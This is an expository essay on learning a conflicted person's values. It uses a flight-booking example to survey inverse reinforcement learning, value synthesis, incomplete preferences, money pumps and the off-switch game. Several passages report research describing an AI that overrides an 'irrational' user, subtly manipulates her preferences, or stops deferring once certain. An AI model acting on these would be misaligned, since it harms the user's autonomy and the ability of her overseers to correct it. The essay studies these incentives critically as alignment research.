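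But different rewards would produce the same behaviour. Suppose she likes owning the membership (+1) and enjoys the exercise (+2), but exercising gives her a bad back afterwards (−6). Before she buys, her best plan is to sign up and go home, which is worth 1. At the gym, exercising is worth 2 − 6/2 = −1, so she goes home. At each choice, her options have the same values as under the earlier rewards, so she would even make the same random mistakes equally often. Yet with these rewards, exercising gives an undiscounted total of −3, and an assistant that pushed her to do it would hurt her.

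Behaviour never determines a reward completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour leaves open a number attached to each state, called a potential, which moves reward between earlier and later stages. These shifts do not change the best policy for someone who discounts by the same fraction at every step. Skalse and Abate prove that the shifts can change the best policy for a hyperbolic discounter in nearly every environment of the kind they study, even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data.

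Other biases cause similar trouble. A driver with limited attention may run over ice patches because he doesn't notice them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that a learner which assumes he sees everything may still find a reward that fits his driving, such as a bonus for touching ice. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found what he wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about the standard noisy-choice model. If every action has some chance of occurring, there is always a reward that fits the behaviour under that model. But if the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, that reward may not reflect what they want.

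### One set of receipts, four explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show that this ambiguity extends to every reward function. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

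If Alice always buys flight A, for example, all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | How she chooses | What she wants | Flight to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the highest score | The thrift reward | A |
| Anti-rational | Picks the lowest score | The time reward | D |
| Biased | Picks the highest score, but feels each dollar as forty when she pays | The time reward | D |
| Habit | Buys A regardless | Could be anything | Unknown |

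More receipts won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite an earlier result about regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the score an agent gets. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible, and without assumptions about how Alice plans, no reward function can be ruled out.

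A preference for simple theories does not eliminate the anti-rational explanation, even though it sounds silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward. Any such pair is enough to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The habit explanation needs little more than that description, since it just adds a reward of zero everywhere. Another absurd explanation, which gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else, is about as short. Finally, every sensible pair (p, R) has a negated version (−p, −R) that predicts the same behaviour and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

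They suspect that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Perhaps the shortest description of human behaviour is a set of wants plus a set of biases, in which case the absurd explanations would have to contain it and would be slightly longer. Even then, the reversed twin would be only a few symbols longer, which gives little protection against an assistant that pursues the exact opposite of what Alice wants.

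### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Ruling out the bad explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a premise about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that observation alone can't establish. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

For Alice, the assumption that people do fairly well by their own standards would rule out the anti-rational explanation, but the assistant still couldn't tell whether she is thrifty or panics when she sees a price. Giving more weight to what she says when nobody is rushing her would favour panic, but someone who thinks people's statements are poor evidence of what they want could just as reasonably give her words less weight.

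Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to keep such assumptions to a minimum. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents plan, assuming that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that its rewards on some tasks are known. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's imprecision outweighed this gain.

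A wrong assumption about a person's bias can also cause harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take and works through the night. If a learner attributes this to a bias toward short-term rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

### Letting the person's own standards decide

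A learner might do better if it could look at how someone thinks as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She could make the same call because she wants money and her cards will probably win, or because she wants to flatter her opponent and his confidence suggests that he will win.

Stuart Armstrong's programme for synthesising a person's values starts from this idea. It uses partial preferences, simple comparisons tied to the mental picture a person had when making them, such as "this trip would be better if it were shorter". The learner extends these to cover more situations, gives each a weight and adds them up. It then uses the person's meta-preferences to adjust the weights.

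Armstrong works out an early version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). Each value v that a person holds has a weight w(v), for how strongly she holds it, and an endorsement e(v, R), for how far it approves or disapproves of a reward R. The final reward is then:

Σ_R max(0, Σ_v w(v) × e(v, R)) × R

Suppose Alice's wish for speed and her wish to save money both have weight 1, and each fully endorses its own reward. B wins, as with the equal average. Now suppose she also wishes she fussed less about small sums, with weight 1 and an endorsement of −0.5 for the thrift reward. Thrift now counts half as much, and C wins at −52. If her disapproval were stronger, the weight on thrift could fall to zero, which is the formula's minimum. Armstrong includes this limit because wanting to care less about something doesn't mean wanting its opposite. Without it, a strong enough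 wish to stop fussing could make the assistant look for expensive flights.

This is more principled than picking a multiplier, but it doesn't avoid the scale problem. Armstrong explicitly leaves aside how to put different rewards on a common scale. If someone again multiplies Alice's thrift reward by ten, the same three wishes lead to B instead of C.

The method also has to deal with preferences the person hasn't formed yet. Armstrong's example is a person torn between eating bacon and staying slim who has never thought about liposuction. A description that begins "lazy people can cheat by" would turn them against it, while one that begins "efficient people can optimise by" would win them over. He proposes averaging over futures in which the person forms a view naturally, without undue influence from the AI. He admits that the result depends on which futures count as natural, and that he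 hasn't settled this.

Meta-preferences can also refer to one another in circles. Armstrong handles this by adjusting the weights in every possible order and averaging the results. He also includes people's preferences about the method itself, such as wanting simplicity to count for more. He aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. It should avoid outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values and give her strong values a strong influence, unless her other values oppose them.

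Charlie Steiner is sympathetic but doubts that so many hand-designed steps will work. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compares the programme to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand until large models with few human-designed parts did better. He suspects that much of the difficulty lies in extracting partial preferences, because the learner has to recover the person's mental picture as well as the comparison. He also trusts an AI less with each extra layer of reasoning about preferences, since people often endorse principles that would be disastrous in practice.

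Steiner added, in discussion with Armstrong, that once someone has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising a person's preferences rather than learning them. Steiner worried that it would be bad publicity to begin every explanation of his own approach by saying that people have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested saying instead that they have no *consistent* preferences, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. That aim is reasonable, but it means the designers' choices partly determine what Alice supposedly wants.

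### Autonomy and lock-in

Of the three methods, synthesis supports autonomy the most, because the result depends partly on the person's own standards. But Armstrong expects many people to reject whatever function an AI computes for them, because they don't like being told what they want. He later suggested involving the person in building the function. He also suggested that, if the function were safe enough, one might want the AI to subtly manipulate her preferences towards it, which would undermine her autonomy.

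Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is less than fully rational, an agent maximising her reward function can gain by overriding her behaviour. They write that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human", though they acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. If an assistant is sure of Alice's reward function and has classified her thrift as a bias, it has an incentive to work around her insistence on a cheap ticket.

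A single function also tends to lock in a conflict, because it records the compromise but not the disagreement behind it. Armstrong describes an AI that predicts someone is equally likely to come to hold a value strongly or hardly at all, so it gives the value an intermediate weight. Whichever happens, the function will no longer match her values. If she would like her values to match it, the AI also has a reason to steer her towards the intermediate weight.

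The learner could recompute the function after every trip, but only if it stored more than the function itself. A price of $1 an hour looks the same whether it is Alice's settled opinion or a midpoint between her conflicting preferences, so a booking system that receives only the function has no reason to ask her about it. But if the assistant shows Alice that it values her time at $1 an hour, she can easily dispute the number, even if she doesn't yet know the right one.

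## Returning a set of candidate reward functions

A learner that doesn't want to hide Alice's conflict behind a figure of $1 an hour can hand over the candidate set, with every reward function it has not ruled out. One option then ranks above another only if it scores higher under all of them:

x is better than y if and only if R(x) > R(y) for every R in the candidate set

Suppose Alice's candidate set contains the time reward, the thrift reward and every blend of the two. The set then covers every price for her time from about eleven cents to nine dollars an hour. Now the airline adds flight E, which costs $7 and takes six hours. E scores −61 under the time reward and −69 under the thrift reward, while B scores −47 and −23. B and C are each cheaper and faster than E, so the assistant can rule out E without knowing how much an hour is worth to her. It can't rule out any of the original four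 flights this way, because each more expensive flight is also shorter. Ruling out flights this way is much like giving every possible self a veto, as ParetoUD does, but without comparing each option to inaction.

An option is admissible if it is best under at least one reward function in the set. If the set contains only the time and thrift rewards, only A and D are admissible. Adding the blends makes B and C admissible too.

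Some options are unbeaten but not admissible. For example, flight F might cost $5 and take four hours. No other flight beats it under every reward in the set, but B is better whenever an hour is worth less than $3, and C is better whenever an hour is worth more than $0.50. Whatever Alice decides an hour is worth, at least one of B and C will be better than F, so the assistant has good reason to drop F.

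### Preferences with gaps

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Standard utility theory assumes that rational preferences are complete. Robert Aumann, who studied utility theory without this assumption in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him as finding it hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

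Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved what remains when completeness goes. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. It keeps the other standard axioms. Preferences must be transitive, they must not change when both lotteries are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome (independence), and they must not jump when probabilities change very slightly (continuity). There is then a set U of utility functions such that

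p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

Here p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome x, and ≿ means "at least as good as". The utility functions serve as reward functions. So if Alice's preferences have gaps but are otherwise orderly, a set of functions can represent them exactly.

A single utility function can't represent some preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" means equal utility, anchovy must have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

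The theorem is also relevant to the scale problem, because multiplying one function in the set by ten, or adding 100 to it, doesn't change any comparison. Alice's preferences therefore determine which prices for her time belong in the set, but not how large the numbers should be.

The earlier example, which takes a dollar off D to tell a gap from indifference, applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument. An assistant that uses the equal average of Alice's two rewards scores A and D the same, so a dollar off D makes it prefer D. Under the candidate set, the discount changes nothing, because D still scores −73 on the thrift reward and A scores −18. D's fare would have to fall to $1.88 before D scored higher than A on every reward in the set.

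*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses that incommensurability is a relation between particular options, not between objectives. Alice may be unable to weigh her savings against her evenings and still be quite sure that B is better than E.

More evidence should narrow the set if Alice has a price for her time that the learner doesn't know, but if she has none, narrowing it would be a mistake until she made up her mind. Philosophers further distinguish incomplete preferences from indeterminate ones. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law. Some take such cases to show that rational preferences can be incomplete, and others that they can be indeterminate. The ranking rule is the same on every reading, so the assistant can't tell from the set alone which one is true of Alice.

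The theorem has an awkward consequence when we compare flight B with a coin toss between A and D. The toss averages −50 under either reward, so B beats it under both. But the set doesn't rank B above either A or D. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and proposes giving up independence. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines Negative Dominance with a principle about what is good for each person, and takes the resulting conflict as a reason to reject incompleteness. In Alice's case, it seems easier to give up Negative Dominance. Both of her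 rewards favour B over the toss, and it would be odd for the assistant to ignore that because it can't rank B against each ticket separately.

### Where the set comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning leads naturally to sets, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the feasible set as all the rewards the person may be optimising. If π is the person's behaviour, J^π(r) is the total reward it earns on average under r, and J*(r) is the most that any behaviour could earn, then r is in the feasible set when

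J^π(r) = J*(r)

This definition fails for a person whose preferences conflict. Buying A is optimal for Alice if an hour is worth at most $0.25 to her, and asking for D is optimal if an hour is worth at least $3, so no value satisfies both conditions. Among rewards that are linear in dollars and hours, the only ones that make both choices optimal give every flight the same score or favour high fares and long flights equally. A learner limited to these rewards would conclude that Alice either doesn't care which flight she gets or likes spending more money and time.

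A looser test gives a different odd result. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) objects that the feasible set accepts or rejects each reward outright, even though some rewards fit the behaviour better than others. A learner could instead accept a reward if the person's choices score only slightly below the best option. Suppose the weights on dollars and hours always add up to ten, as they do in the time and thrift rewards. Under the equal average, A and D each fall 15 points short of B. Under every other blend, at least one of Alice's choices falls more than 15 points short of the best option. As the learner lowers its tolerance towards 15, it discards the time and thrift rewards first and is eventually left with only the average, which neither her words nor her purchases suggested.

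Evidence from people who choose imperfectly can help when they all want the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding demonstrations from less competent people can shrink the feasible set considerably, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tries to recover the true set from such demonstrations alone. But a learner that treated Alice's words and purchases as two imperfect attempts at the same goal would be assuming that her preferences don't conflict.

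A method built for disagreement between people fits her better. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) start with many random reward functions and shuffle the recorded comparisons. They go through the comparisons one at a time, keeping only the functions that agree with each one, or all the remaining functions if none agrees. When two comparisons contradict each other, the earlier one takes precedence. They repeat this with new orderings, make small random changes to the surviving functions and start again.

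If Alice's record contained ten comparisons favouring A over D and one favouring D over A, the lone comparison would come first in about one ordering in eleven. Functions that favour speed would therefore tend to survive, whereas the Bayesian learner in the earlier example nearly eliminated them after two purchases. But the method tends to select functions at the extremes, so it might leave out the blends that make B and C admissible. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed it for groups, and applying it to one person means treating her as several people who each know what they want.

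Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards remain possible for a naive hyperbolic discounter who, like their gym-goer, chooses with Boltzmann noise. Two rewards are indistinguishable if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value she assigns to every available action by the same amount. A similar result holds for sophisticated discounters. A learner that returned the whole set would leave both exercising and going home admissible for the gym-goer, so the assistant would have no grounds for pushing her to exercise.

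Economists can rank options without reward functions. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), rank x above y roughly when the person never chooses y while x is available, whatever the conditions. They show that, under weak assumptions, this ranking has no cycles, and that any criterion that distinguishes more options overrules some choice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the ranking as a way to respect choices without making unverifiable assumptions about the goals behind them.

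If Alice's request counts as a choice, the rule can't rank A against D, because she has chosen each while the other was available. But it ranks both above B and C, which she has never chosen, and so rules out the apparent compromise. This result depends on a short record, though, and a single purchase of B would undo it, just as a single lapse could erase a ranking that had held for years. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule can't always discriminate between options, and suggest refining it. One refinement would be to ignore the purchases Alice made in a panic, but someone would have to decide which purchases those were.

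Learners that return reward functions need similar judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour, so a set that excluded nothing would include rewards for wasting time and money. A learner using that set could not rank even B above E. Returning a set postpones choosing a price for Alice's time, but the designers still have to decide which prices are plausible.

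### Three ways to act on a set

The most permissive rule is to book any admissible flight. With the blends included, that allows A, B, C or D. Two stricter rules pick one flight by looking at how badly things could turn out. Maximin picks the option with the best worst score:

choose x to maximise min over R of R(x)

Minimax regret looks at the gap between an option's score and the best available score under the same reward, and picks the option whose largest gap is smallest:

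choose x to minimise max over R of (best available R − R(x))

The best available score is −18 under both rewards, from D under the time reward and A under the thrift reward.

| Flight | Time reward | Thrift reward | Worst score | Time regret | Thrift regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −82 | −18 | −82 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| B | −47 | −23 | **−47** | 29 | 5 | **29** |
| C | −24 | −56 | −56 | 6 | 38 | 38 |
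| D | −18 | −82 | −82 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

Both rules pick B. Adding the blends doesn't change this, because a flight's worst score and largest regret always occur at one of the two extremes.

Both rules bring back the scale problem, however. If someone multiplies the thrift reward by ten, the worst scores become −180 for A, −230 for B, −560 for C and −820 for D, so maximin switches to A. Minimax regret still picks B, whose largest regret is now 50, compared with 64 for A. At twenty times the original scale, B's largest regret is 100, so minimax regret also switches to A. Maximin also depends on where each reward has its zero. Adding 100 to every time score makes thrift the worst score for every flight, so maximin again picks A. This change doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses only differences within each reward.

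Booking any admissible flight avoids the problem completely, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which flight is best under it, and the blends still cover the same range of prices. But this rule allows all four flights, so the assistant has to choose among them on some other basis.

In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) soften maximin because one low score shouldn't always outweigh everything else. They mean this for conflicts among one person's values as well as disagreements between people, and they accept that there may be no precise conversion rate between values. One of their functions adds up 1 − e^(−x) for each score x, so low scores weigh far more than high ones. For Alice's flights, this gives almost the same answer as maximin, since e^82 is so much larger than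 e^47. With smaller numbers, the high scores would matter more. The formula also has a scaling factor for each value, which they set to 1 in their experiments. They suggest that a person could specify these factors or a system could learn them, but either way the same choice of scale has to be made.

### The money pump

An assistant that can book any admissible flight may fall into a version of the earlier loop of swaps. The set doesn't rank A against D, or D against A with a $1 fee, so the assistant may swap A for D and then pay a dollar to get A back.

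Chang suggested this kind of money pump in 1997. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers it a weak one, because the assistant might keep D and an assistant that thought ahead would refuse the first swap. He builds another in which that caution costs money. The assistant again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance:

1. Pay $1 to keep A and stop, or continue.
2. Pay $2 to keep A and stop, or continue.
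3. Take D and stop, or continue.
4. Choose between A for free and D with a $1 fee.

The assistant reasons backwards. At the last stage it might choose either option, since neither ranks above the other. At stage 3, continuing could leave it with D and a fee to pay, and couldn't lead to anything it ranks above D, so it would take D. At stage 2, the choice is in effect between D and A with a $2 fee, and it might choose either. At stage 1, continuing could therefore leave it with A and a $2 fee, and couldn't lead to anything it ranks above A with a $1 fee. So it pays the $1 fee, although it could have kept A without paying anything by continuing to the end.

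The argument that incomplete preferences are irrational depends on these premises:

- A gap between two options survives a small worsening of either one.
- A rational agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
- It is irrational to pay for something one knew one could keep for free, and if preferences force an otherwise rational agent to do so, the preferences are at fault.
- If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational.
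- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on options that are no longer available.

Gustafsson uses the last three to justify the caution at stages 1 and 3. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the final premise Decision-Tree Separability.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* rejects that premise's role in the argument. An agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. If the assistant turns down A with a $1 fee, it can't later accept A with a $2 fee, and if it turns down D, it can't later accept D with a fee. It can therefore refuse to pay at the first two stages and end up with A or D for free. Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and the agent can foresee the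 offers and its own later choices. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns the idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and sets out conditions under which an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

Gustafsson replies that the policy gives weight to a sunk cost. At the last stage, D without a fee is no longer available, so having turned it down earlier gives the assistant no reason to avoid D with a fee. An agent may stick to its earlier plan, but departing from it wouldn't be irrational, which is all Gustafsson's argument requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead think the replies by Thornley and Petersen strongly challenge Decision-Tree Separability itself.

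Thornley's reply seems sufficient for a value learner. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Designers can build the policy into an assistant. At the last stage, the set ranks neither option above the other, so remembering what the assistant turned down makes the outcome no worse by the set's standards and saves Alice a dollar.

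Some critics say that such an agent effectively has complete preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising a utility function. Thornley replies that this argument considers only one rule, under which the agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what it already has. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's rule merely narrows the agent's options at the start instead of gradually.

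The policy can fail Alice when she changes her mind. Suppose the assistant turns down D at $9, and the next day she decides that time matters most. D now costs $10. It is still her best flight, but the policy forbids it because it is worse than the $9 ticket the assistant turned down. Thornley's guarantee assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. An assistant serving someone who is still deciding would have to discard its list of refusals whenever she made up her mind.

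### What the set does for Alice

Unlike a single function, a set doesn't invent a rate of exchange for Alice, and in that way it respects her autonomy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that steer people who haven't yet formed a preference into the careers the systems are programmed to treat as best. An assistant with a candidate set wouldn't treat any one of A, B, C and D as best.

But it might acquire one as soon as it had to act. If it books any admissible flight, it makes an arbitrary choice that Alice might reasonably have wanted to make herself. If it uses maximin or minimax regret, it will book B on every trip like this one for as long as the set stays the same, as if Alice had a settled preference for compromise when she is actually undecided.

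A learner that only ever removes reward functions from the set can lock in Alice's current preferences, because a preference that disappears from the set can never return. If an assistant has narrowed the set to reward functions that favor low prices, it would have to widen it again when Alice gets a better-paid job. To do that, it needs to keep the evidence and its dates as well as the set. Alice might also start caring about something the set never included, such as whether she can sleep on the plane.

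A more serious objection is that the set does little to help Alice resolve her conflict. The assistant can use it to show her which flight is best at each price she might put on her time, so she can see what her choice depends on. It can do the same for flights she has never seen. By contrast, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a bare list of comparisons would take a lot of space and give little or no guidance about new options. But the set doesn't show whether Alice is giving in to temptation, has changed her mind or sincerely values both things, which she may need to know before deciding. The shortlist also grows as she cares about more things. Flight E is excluded because B is cheaper and faster, but E would be admissible if it were the only flight without an overnight layover and the set included reward functions that gave this enough weight.

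## Staying uncertain and deferring to the person

With a probability distribution over the candidate rewards, rather than just a set of them, the assistant can treat one price for Alice's time as more likely than another. It can then compute each flight's expected score, which is the average of the flight's scores under the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the time and thrift rewards are the only candidates, flight D has the best expected score when the probability of the thrift reward is below 19%, C between 19% and 41%, B between 41% and 87.5%, and A above 87.5%.

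Someone has to supply the starting probabilities, and with a poor model of how Alice chooses, seeing her choose just one more cheap ticket can turn them into near-certainty. Calculating expected scores also means adding the two rewards together, so the scale problem returns.

A distribution on its own is no better than a single function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it had the average reward. Even odds on time and thrift are then equivalent to a price of $1 an hour. The uncertainty matters only if something could still reduce it, and the obvious source of information is Alice, so this output combines the distribution with deferring to her.

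### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot considering an action that is worth u to a person. Only the person knows u. The robot can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)]. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

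E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Suppose the assistant finds Alice a fast, non-refundable ticket. The ticket is worth 40 to her if she cares more about time (probability 0.6) and −60 if she cares more about money (probability 0.4). Buying it is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Deferring to Alice is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24, because she will refuse the ticket if it is bad for her. If the assistant were 99% sure that she cares more about time, buying would be worth 39 and deferring 39.6. Deferring stops being better only when the assistant is certain whether the ticket is good or bad for her.

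But people make mistakes. If Alice decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 24(1 − e) − 24e, or 24 − 48e. That is 19.2 at a 10% error rate and zero at 50%. The more confident the assistant is, the more reliable Alice must be for deferring to be the better choice. If it is 99% sure that she cares more about time, she must err less than about 1.5% of the time. Sometimes the assistant is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

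They also derive a formula for a person who sometimes errs. If the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as u rises, and a correction is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

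If designers try to guarantee deference by making the robot extremely unsure, it will make worse choices, because it will be less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of options.

### Two meanings of 50%

The off-switch argument assumes that u has a definite value that the person's decision can reveal. If a learner reports "50% time, 50% thrift", it could mean that Alice has a settled priority and the learner doesn't know which it is. It could also mean that Alice is half committed to each, or that she acts on each half the time.

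If the figure reflects the assistant's ignorance of what Alice wants, she would give much the same answer on ten similar trips, and the assistant could learn what it needs to know from her veto. But if Alice is divided, her ten answers might split five and five. The assistant should then leave the figure unchanged, because her veto shows only which preference she was acting on when it asked.

The value of deferring to a divided person depends on which side's evaluation counts. Suppose the side of Alice that wants speed values the fast ticket at 40 and is present 70% of the time, while her other side values it at −60. Buying the ticket without asking is then worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average. If only the side that answers counts, deferring is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, because the other side would decline the ticket. But counting only the side that answers is the real-time reward again,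 and the assistant could get 40 every time by asking just after a long flight, when the side that wants speed is sure to be present.

Suppose instead that both sides always count, in proportion to how often they are present. The ticket is then worth 10 whichever side answers. Alice still refuses it 30% of the time, so deferring is worth only 7. An assistant that has described her division perfectly therefore has a reason to buy the ticket without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot certain of u has no reason to defer to anyone who might decide wrongly.

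On the simplest account of autonomy, Alice's refusal should stand because she made it, whether or not it is evidence of anything. In the off-switch argument, her decision matters only as information, so the argument can't justify deferring to her on those grounds.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some values can't be measured against each other, the "true utility function" the learner is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

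### How a divided person comes to look irrational

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message about it. The person has a utility function and some random error in her choices. Her message is a set of comparisons between options. The robot uses them to estimate her utilities, then proposes a replacement for whatever she would otherwise do. It can carry out the proposal, do nothing, or defer and let her choose, possibly with an error. Whether it should defer depends on both players:

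| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the better alternative | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

Because real people make mistakes, a robot has a reason to defer to them only if it represents its own uncertainty. Many standard machine learning models return only a single best estimate, so they don't represent uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept a distribution sometimes did, and the accuracy of the approximation made little difference.

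The next result concerns a person who makes no errors but has two utility functions and no fixed rate of exchange between them. If she must choose between options that she can't compare, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that she improvises a weight w for the first utility function and 1 − w for the second. The weight varies a little from one occasion to the next, around an average t. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on each function. She picks x whenever w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂ is positive, which happens with probability of about:

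Φ( (t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) )

Here τ is the typical variation in the weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. The formula has the same form as a standard model of someone who has one utility function and makes random errors.

Suppose Alice's weight on time averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.1. She picks B over C about 81% of the time and is equally likely to pick A or D, but she always prefers B to flight E, which is more expensive and slower. A learner that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she answers some questions reliably and others carelessly, but her answers to the second group vary because her values conflict. If the learner also becomes certain of its estimate, it no longer has any reason to defer to her.

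Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns several utility functions and ranks options as a candidate set does. They prove that deferring to a person who makes no errors is then never worse than the alternatives, whether or not the robot is certain.

This restores Alice's veto, but it also favours whatever she already has, because she is assumed to keep her existing option unless the proposal is clearly better. She therefore keeps a ticket for B if the assistant proposes C, and keeps a ticket for C if it proposes B.

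Their method can also distinguish the two meanings of 50%. A learner can hold a probability distribution over *sets* of utility functions. The probabilities represent what the learner doesn't know, and the sets represent what the person hasn't settled. For example, it might give a 70% probability to Alice having one price for her time and 30% to her having two values with no rate of exchange between them. In one demonstration, a learner saw 100 choices by a simulated person who could pick more than one option, and it recovered two utility functions that would produce the same choices.

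### Deferring over many rounds

The off-switch game is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant both try to maximise the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. Researchers have begun to solve large assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers repeated rounds in which the person's preference may change every round. The assistant sees what the person does and how well each round turned out, but never the preference. The paper's algorithms eventually achieve at least 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP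 = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The changing preference could stand for whichever side of Alice is present that day. But this requires Alice to follow one of the algorithms herself, and the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts, so that the assistant can't alter it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences respond to earlier rounds, as they would if Alice got used to slow flights.

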